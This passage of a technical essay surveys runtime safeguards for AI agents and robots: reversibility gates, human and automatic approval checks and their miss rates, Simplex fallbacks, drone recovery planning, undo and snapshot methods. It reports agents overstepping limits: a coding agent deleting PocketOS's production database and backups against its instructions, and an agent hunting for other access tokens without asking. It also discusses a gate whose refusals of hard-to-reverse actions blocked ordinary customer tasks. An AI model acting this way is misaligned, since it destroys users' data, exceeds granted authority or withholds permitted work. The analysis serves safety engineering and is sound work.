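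In tests on simulated customer service, POLAR raised average task reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models on airline tasks. On retail tasks, reward fell for five of the six, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. Reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Task reward measures whether the agent did its job, not how much harm POLAR prevented, but the drops show that refusing actions because they are hard to reverse can keep the agent from doing that job. Customers often want something irreversible, and then asking for confirmation makes more sense than refusing.

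### When a deletion has a backup

Whether an agent can undo a tool call depends on the situation as well as the tool. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to a software project, so it may erase a day's work, though it may do no harm if there are no such changes. The automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore receives the project's current status before it evaluates such a command.

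Waghmare and Sufi found a similar dependence on context when they closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered text from a rich-text editor, but all three recovered it when the page saved every change locally. The browsers' settings and the testing methods also differed, so the results are not a fair comparison of the browsers, but they show that "close tab" can't be classed as always reversible or always irreversible.

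Backups matter most for deletions, but an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, shows how they can fail. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. In April 2026, a coding agent tried to fix a login credential problem by deleting a storage volume that it treated as part of a test environment. This deleted the production database and its backups, which were on the same volume. The newest usable copy was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

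The agent later said it had guessed instead of checking. A language model's explanation of an earlier action is weak evidence of what caused it, so we cannot attribute the incident to a collapsed representation or any other internal failure. It is clearer that a gate that checked only whether backups existed would have classed the deletion as recoverable.

A better test is whether a recent copy will survive the proposed action and the company can restore it. For a database with an independent copy from an hour ago, L is about an hour of lost data plus the cost of the interruption. At PocketOS, L was three months of data. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower a call's class because of a saved copy, but only if the system confirms the copy before the call runs. If the copy fails, the call keeps its original class.

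Engineers can also make actions less dangerous. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has executed an action, a better model or prompt cannot reduce the unavoidable loss from compensating for it. That loss depends on the tools. Adding a way to cancel an order, or moving the irreversible step to the end of a workflow, reduces L for every agent that uses the tools.

### Learning what can be undone

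Nobody can write a complete list of reversible actions for a robot that moves among unfamiliar objects. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, proposed learning reversibility from experience. They define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as

φ(s, a) = the highest probability, over all possible policies, of ever returning to s after taking a

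An action with φ = 1 is reversible and one with φ = 0 is irreversible. Calculating φ exactly would require a search through everything the agent could do next, so the researchers train a network on the easier task of predicting which of two observations from the same run, shown in random order, came first. In recordings of a kitchen, many glasses might go from whole to broken, but none from broken to whole. The network learns to predict with high confidence that the whole glass came first, which suggests that breaking a glass is irreversible. Doors go from open to closed about as often as from closed to open, so the network cannot tell which came first.

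From these predictions, they compute an estimate, φ̄, of how often the original state comes after the states that the action leads to. They prove that

φ̄(s, a) ≥ ½ φ_π(s, a)

where φ_π is the probability of returning under the policy π that produced the recordings. If φ̄ is 0.05, the chance of returning under that policy is at most 10%. One version of their method uses this estimate as a gate, rejecting any action that scores below a threshold and drawing another from the policy.

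In a simple grid world where walking on grass spoils it permanently, an agent with this gate learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, although it learned more slowly. The estimates were also accurate in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Judging reversibility in Sokoban takes more than recognising a box beside a wall, because the player can sometimes undo a push against a wall. In one case, this takes at least 17 moves.

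The method can wrongly classify an action as irreversible because the agent habitually doesn't reverse it. If an agent always visits one room before another, the network may treat going back as impossible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that keep learning and act partly at random. They prove that if every action always has a probability of at least ρ, then φ̄ is at least ρᴷ/2 for an action that the agent can reverse in K steps. This guarantee is very weak when K is large. With ρ = 0.1 and K = 17, the lower bound is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for any practical threshold to rely on.

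Later researchers used the estimate in other ways and tried to fix its weaknesses. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, so that a learning robot can ask for help when, for example, it has pushed an object off the table. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that the original method uses one threshold for every situation and misses recoveries that take longer than its time window. They instead record whether the agent returns to a state within K steps, and keep a running average of the results for each action in each state.

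Their agent also returns to the previous state when an action turns out badly. In a simulated walk along a cliff, falls decreased by more than 99.8%, and the researchers found in their own tests that most of the gain came from going back, not from the reversibility estimate. But the program goes back by resetting the simulation, which a real robot that has fallen off a cliff can't do, so the result provides little evidence about actions that are truly irreversible.

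Learned estimates of reversibility do not measure how bad an outcome would be, since spoiling grass and destroying a database can be equally irreversible. They can also fail on the same unfamiliar inputs that a monitor is meant to detect. A network that estimates reversibility from observations relies on its own internal representation, which may not distinguish a storage volume with independent backups from one without. For software agents, querying the backup system directly is usually easier and safer.

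### What reviewers catch

The example at the start of this section assumed that a review catches 80% of errors. Anthropic's figures suggest that people who approve an agent's commands one at a time catch far fewer. Claude Code originally asked users before running commands or changing files, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

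Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

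These testers had no real project to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own work. Still, the decline within sessions is good evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. With r = 0.136 instead of 0.8, reviewing the $1 million action without an alarm would save only $14 on average, less than the review costs. The action still shouldn't proceed unchecked, because the problem is the quality of the review, which an operator can improve by asking less often and providing better information.

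Review capacity is also limited. At ten minutes each, the 5,085 alarms in the example would take about 850 hours to review. When there are more alarms than reviewers can handle, reviewers should start with those that have the highest p × r × L per minute of review time. Partnership on AI warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who use it.

Gates based on reversibility alone generate many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted how many approval requests different rules would have made. Their own gate would have made 1,904, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. A rule that required approval only for high-severity actions would have made 1,087. In a separate set of 29 runs where planted instructions had misled the agent, that rule held only 9 of the harmful actions, while a simple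 read/write rule held 18 and their gate held all 29. Their gate's advantage came entirely from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data.

People may review whole plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some rejections were probably about preference, not danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents require more than a human in the loop.

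### Automatic checks before an action

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses simple rules to allow most actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A second language model judges the rest, which include many shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. When the model blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

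This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed. However, Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and clearly dangerous commands are easy cases. Anthropic's earlier figures are more informative about hard cases. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what an employee had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not cover some file edits.

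Automatic checks are worth running on many more actions than human review, mainly because they are cheap. If a check costs one cent and catches 89% of errors, it is worth running even when no alarm has been raised, on any action that could cause a loss of more than about $107. For the $20 review, that threshold is $237,000. It therefore makes sense to check nearly every action automatically and have people review only the few with the largest possible losses. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

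The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve a bad action, and a collapse in the agent's representation does not directly affect it. But in the example of the protected customer records, the comment about the court order is in a tool result, so the checking model would not see it. It might still block the deletion because the request was vague and the effect permanent, but it could not tell the protected rows from the disposable ones. Neither could a human reviewer who saw only the command. A useful request for approval would include the table's definition, the number of affected rows and the date of the last independent backup.

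Anthropic separates honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test resource, from overeager actions, where the agent understands the goal but exceeds its authority. Overeager actions are competent but unauthorised, which makes them a different failure from representational collapse. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. A gate that judges an action by its possible effects and by what the user authorised can stop both kinds of failure.

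## Stopping, falling back and undoing

A software agent can usually wait for a reviewer at little risk, because holding a delete command leaves the database unchanged. A drone in flight keeps moving while a person or program decides what to do, and some possible landing sites go out of reach. Physical systems therefore need a safe behaviour ready before the alarm. Software systems can often reverse an action later, but only if they have kept what they need to reverse it.

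### A simple controller behind a complex one

In runtime assurance, a trusted program checks an untrusted one and can take over from it. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha explained in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *S3A* (2012) mentions its use in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft.

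A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one, which may be a neural network, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safety controller does less, perhaps only braking or hovering, and is simple enough to verify. In each control cycle, a decision module checks the complex controller's next command and either passes it on or switches to the safety controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the safety controller computes commands continuously, so a backup command is always ready.

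The system has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit, and recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system safe from that state onward.

Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a wall, and its safety controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 6 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not yet hit anything, so its state is admissible. But it will hit the wall whatever the safety controller does, so the state is not recoverable.

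The decision module must also allow for the time between checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the robot, moving at 10 metres per second, could travel another metre and reach 10.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 10.6 metres to stop, so the module has to switch once the wall is less than about 11.6 metres away. Designers commonly build in this margin by shrinking the recoverable region according to how fast the state can change in one time step.

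The guarantee holds only if the model of the robot is right. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot would switch at 11.6 metres as designed and still hit the wall at about 6.5 metres per second. A designer can assume weak braking everywhere, but then the safety controller takes over much too often on dry floors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current designs. Conditions that engineers work out in advance take little computation to check, but they depend on an accurate description of the recoverable region and become overcautious when that description is restrictive.

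Some newer designs carry out the safety proof while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the safety controller, so that controller can be a neural network too. In these designs, the program checks a whole sequence of commands before accepting it, and falls back on the last safe sequence it stored if the check fails or takes too long. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

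### When the fallback shares the fault

A Simplex system is safe only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. One remedy is to run the trusted parts on a separate chip, as *S3A* does to protect against malware.

Separate hardware does not help if all the parts receive the same wrong information. In the wall example, the decision module needs the distance to the wall. Suppose the wall is glass, and the camera network that guides the robot also supplies that distance. If the network's features are the same for glass as for open floor, the decision module receives a large distance and never switches. The proof is still correct for the state the module received, but the robot is in a different state.

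Running several copies of the network would not help either, because they would all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copying a component gives little protection against the correlated faults common in learned systems, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. An ultrasonic sensor, which times an echo, would detect the glass wall. A second camera network with a different design would be weaker protection, because it may have learned from similar pictures and lost the same distinction.

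*Synergistic Simplex* applies the Simplex architecture to perception, using a simple, verifiable method to back up the learned one in detecting obstacles. It also lets the two methods work together. The paper describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller sends information to the complex controller to avoid unnecessary switches. The safety controller stays independent when information flows only in that direction. If information also flows the other way, designers must ensure that a confident error by the learned component cannot cancel a correct detection by the simple one.

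A monitor that reads a policy's activations should not be the only trigger for the fallback, because it can miss a thorough collapse of the policy's internal representations. The distance check in a Simplex system triggers the fallback whenever the robot is about to leave the region from which it can recover, whether or not the input is familiar.

### A fast alarm and a slower decision

Braking or landing at once is sometimes the wrong response. A drone that meets something strange above a busy street might do better to continue, hover or fly to another landing site. A large language model can often choose sensibly among these options, but may take several seconds to do so.

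*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called AESOP for this problem. An object detector first turns what the camera sees into a list of short descriptions, such as "a drone on the red box". A small language model turns the list into a vector, which the program compares with vectors from earlier, uneventful flights. The system raises an alarm if the current vector is less similar to its closest matches than 95% of the earlier vectors are to theirs.

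The alarm starts a larger language model, which uses the description to choose between continuing and one of several prepared responses. Each response takes the drone to a recovery region, a set of states in which it can remain safely, such as being on the ground in a particular field.

A planner keeps those regions within reach while the larger model works. In every cycle it computes a normal route and a route to each recovery region under consideration. If K is the longest time the model may take, the recovery routes must have the same commands for the first K steps:

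uᵢ(t), …, uᵢ(t + K) = uⱼ(t), …, uⱼ(t + K) for all recovery routes i and j

where u is a command. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch. The routes separate only at the end of it, so every region that was available at the alarm is still available when the answer arrives. In practice, the drone tends to slow down and descend. The normal route has to share only its first command with the recovery routes, so in ordinary flight the precaution has little effect.

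The researchers proved that the drone reaches the chosen region within the planning horizon if the model of its motion is accurate, a recovery route exists at the start and the language model's answer arrives within K. In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP always reached the region the language model chose. A planner that kept recovery routes open but did not account for the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

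The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, based on another study's figure for GPT-4. In the researchers' own measurements, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, while the simulated planner looked only 4 seconds ahead. The 100% result therefore shows that the planner works when the delay has a known and fairly short limit. An operator would also need a default response for answers that come too late. Sinha and colleagues leave that to future work.

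Even if the drone can reach the chosen region, the choice may be wrong. In a separate test with descriptions of scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning selected a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. For GPT-3.5, which the researchers used on the real drone, the figures were 82% and 28%. So even with GPT-4 and a perfect planner, the air taxi would have continued its flight in about one in nine of the dangerous cases.

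On the real drone, the system made the right choice in the reported scenarios. It diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding zone when both were occupied. When the detector raised an alarm about a keyboard on the ground, GPT-3.5 decided the drone could land as planned.

AESOP's anomaly detector does not read the drone's control policy, so a fault in the policy does not carry over to it, but it depends on the object detector. In a driving simulator, a version using the language model Mistral had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 when given correct descriptions of each scene, but at most 0.70 with the object detector's real output. The object detector had learned from photographs and often described the simulator's ordinary stop signs as "an image of a stop sign". One test anomaly was a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, so the descriptions no longer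 distinguished it from an ordinary sign. The anomaly detector was meant to guard against this kind of lost distinction, but here it happened one stage earlier, in the object detector.

### Preparing the response before the alarm

Later work does the slow reasoning before an emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for possible landing sites during normal flight. A vision-language model marks them in the camera image, using general descriptions such as "empty flat roofs", and the program stores their coordinates. Another model lists hazards the surroundings might contain, such as high temperatures or people nearby.

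After an alarm, FORTRESS can plan a route without either model. For each point on a possible route, it compares a description of the surroundings with the stored hazards. It treats the point as dangerous if that description is closer to any hazard than nearly all known safe scenes are. It then searches for a route that avoids these points and ordinary obstacles. If there is no safe route to one site, it tries the next.

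The table compares the timings. The two teams used different onboard computers, so small differences mean little.

| System | Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Describe the scene and compare it with past flights | Every cycle | 0.05 s |
| AESOP | Plan all routes | Every cycle | 0.02 s |
| AESOP | Choose a response with GPT-3.5 | After the alarm | 3.1 s |
| AESOP | Choose a response with GPT-4 | After the alarm | 18.9 s |
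| FORTRESS | Find landing sites | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| FORTRESS | List hazards, depending on the model | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s |
| FORTRESS | Check for hazards | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| FORTRESS | Plan a route | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

Ganai and colleagues report that FORTRESS also judges hazards more accurately than reasoning models that answer on the spot. This is true if one picks the best embedding model (which turns descriptions into vectors) separately for each dataset, giving balanced accuracies of 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for road vehicles and 0.90 for a walking robot. But the embedding model that did best on boats scored only 0.73 on the walking robot. It averaged 0.86 over the three datasets, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, so the clear gain from FORTRESS is in speed.

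In simulated city flights, FORTRESS planned successfully more often than a planner based on AESOP, and its routes were safer, largely because the AESOP-based planner did not try to avoid hazards such as a burning building on the way to its landing site. FORTRESS treats hazards as fixed circles, so it does not account for ones that move, such as a fire engine. Engineers also have to write the general types of refuge themselves. The drone needs something safe to do during the 1.3 seconds FORTRESS takes to plan. AESOP's shared routes would provide that, so the two methods could probably work together.

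### Cruise and Waymo

Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show how a fallback can fail. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The fallback was to pull over, which clears the road for other traffic and is the right response to many minor collisions. In its recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. In a technical review for Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that the woman's legs were in view of a side camera. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

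These findings concern the software's outputs, and are consistent both with a representation that lost the pedestrian and with one that kept her while a later step discarded a weak detection. The public reports do not include activations, so we cannot tell from them which happened. In either case, the design made the choice of fallback depend on the taxi's own classification of the crash, at the moment when that classification was least reliable. After an impact with an unknown object, a vehicle needs less information to stay still than to move.

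Stopping can be risky when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's taxis stopped in the road. According to Waymo, its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in a burst, and the backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion.

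Such a backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical team of 50 workers who each need 30 seconds per request, the team can answer 100 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, then after 20 minutes 1,000 requests are waiting and a new one waits 10 minutes for a worker. A team large enough for ordinary days falls behind here because a common cause makes many requests arrive at once. The expected-loss rule for holding an action doesn't account for this either, because it estimates the burden of each review as if there were no others.

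Waymo's vehicles apparently recognised the dark traffic lights, and they were designed to respond by asking for help. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the network's internal representations failed to distinguish between inputs. An operator can test for this kind of failure without examining activations, by simulating an event that makes the whole fleet call for help and measuring how long the replies take. Each vehicle also needs a response that works without a reply, such as leaving the junction before stopping.

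### Delayed commits and snapshots

Software can let an action happen provisionally, unlike a moving car. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to judge the code before it runs. Their program therefore lets the agent act, then lets the user inspect the result and keep or undo it. They describe the design but do not measure how often the undo works.

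One of the two methods GoEX offers for databases uses transactions, a standard feature that groups changes together. The agent makes its changes, but the database makes them permanent only when the user commits them, and discards them if the user rolls back. This delayed commit comes with the database's own guarantees, but other users may have to wait until the transaction ends.

The other method makes the change immediately and keeps a reverse command written by a language model. Before relying on the reverse command, GoEX runs both commands on a small artificial copy of the database and checks that the original contents are restored. Suppose the agent marks all "pending" orders as "closed", and the reverse command marks all "closed" orders as "pending". The test succeeds if the artificial copy has no closed orders to begin with, but on the real database the reverse command also reopens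 every order that staff had closed earlier.

The same language model writes the command, the command to undo it, and the test database. If the model has misread the table, all three may contain the same error, much as the camera network's errors affected both the robot and its decision module. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a model-written reversal is not guaranteed to work, and let developers restrict the agent to actions for which they have supplied the reversal themselves.

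Staged writes achieve something similar over a longer period. The database agent could move protected rows to a holding table instead of deleting them, and a separate program would delete them 30 days later. Nobody has to approve the move in advance, and anyone who notices they are gone within the 30 days can restore them. The agent must not have permission to empty the holding table, or it could permanently delete the rows before the 30 days are up.

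A snapshot saves the state before an action so the system can return to it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) does this for the files a coding agent changes. Its method slowed operations by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds each, a small delay for a task that takes minutes.

Snapshots become less useful when other work follows the mistake. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on 300 tasks in which an agent changed the software around itself, such as its own settings. Each task involved undoing one change while keeping a valid change made after it. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it also erased the later change. Restoring only the values that the first change touched worked in all 300 when the later change affected a different part of the software, but in only 159 when both affected the same part.

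*EvoUndo*'s own method uses a language model to write a recovery program for each change. It succeeded in 243 and 131 tasks. Restoring simple saved values succeeded in all of those tasks and in 57 and 28 more. Where a system can record the old values, restoring them seems a better way to undo a change than running a model-written program.

### Compensating actions and their limits

Many actions take place in systems that the agent's operator does not control, so no snapshot can cover them. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, restoring the agent's files does not end the rental, so the agent has to send another command to shut the server down.

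In database engineering, a saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If one step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps. An agent that books a trip might reserve a car, charge a card and then find that the flight is full. The saga then refunds the card and cancels the car reservation. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) notes that a saga does not isolate its steps from the outside world. Before the refund arrives, the charge might push the customer's account into overdraft, and the refund would not cancel the bank's fee.

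*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that rollback is harder when several agents are involved. If one agent reserves a car and another arranges a driver for it, cancelling the reservation means the second agent has to undo its work too. The paper identifies rollback as the part of its design that current software is furthest from meeting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to roll back.

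Recovery can also cause harm. *Always-On Agents* describes systems that restart after a failure and repeat actions they had already completed, such as payments. A common safeguard is to give each payment a unique number, so that the payment service ignores a second request with the same number. The agent must log the number before sending the payment, because it would lose the number if it crashed after sending the payment but before logging it.

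None of these methods can take back a message that someone has read, although GoEX gives deleting a chat message as an example of undo. They also can't take back a leaked password or a trade that another party has acted on. An agent can send a correction, and an operator can replace the password, but neither step reverses the original action. Holding outgoing messages in a queue for ten minutes does help, because they don't leave the system during that time.

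Interfaces should show users which actions can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary screen applications, proposes an undo window that lists the steps it can restore and marks the ones it cannot. A single "undo all" button could encourage people to approve actions they would otherwise have examined.

For actions that nobody can undo, Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting the damage. For example, an agent that only needs to read email should not have permission to send it. GoEX stores the user's passwords and access keys locally and is meant to release only those the task requires. It chooses them by looking for service names in the user's request, so it can easily release keys the task doesn't need. "Tell Ana on Slack that the Stripe invoice is late" names Stripe, a payment service, so GoEX could release the payment key as well. *Agentao*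 (2026) recommends refusing an action when it is unclear whether the agent is authorized to take it.

Unlike most of these protections, narrow permissions work without an estimate of whether the agent is failing. If the agent's key does not allow it to delete production data, the agent cannot use that key to do so, whatever its activations contain.

### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database and backups is a test case for most of these methods. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. A person watching the screen could hardly have stopped it, and an alarm raised after the call would have come too late.

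Jacobs reports Crane's complaints that Railway's interface did not require confirmation and that the access key's permissions were so broad that the agent could reach production from the test environment. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the deletion bypassed a "soft delete" feature, which would have kept the data for a time. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but no program enforced that rule.

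A key limited to the test environment would have blocked the call. A mandatory holding period would have made it reversible, and backups in a separate account would have survived it. Each of these safeguards works without detecting that anything is wrong with the agent.

Press accounts disagree about how much was lost. Jacobs says the company permanently lost its most recent three months of data, and that staff rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. The accounts may date from different days. If the later recovery was complete, the company lost only a few days to disruption and emergency work, but it could not have counted on recovery when the data disappeared.

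They also differ on what the agent was asked to do. Business Today reports that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", while the agent wrote, in an explanation Crane published, that nobody had asked it to delete anything. All of this comes from Crane's account or the agent's text, and neither includes measurements of the model's activations.

If the agent's explanation is accurate, it is evidence against representational collapse. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether the test and production environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. In that case, its input never showed whether the volume was shared, so no representation of that input could have preserved that fact. A monitor that compares activations with those of normal runs might have found nothing unusual, because agents often delete test volumes harmlessly. The agent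 needed to query Railway about what the volume contained, and a program could have required that query before any deletion.
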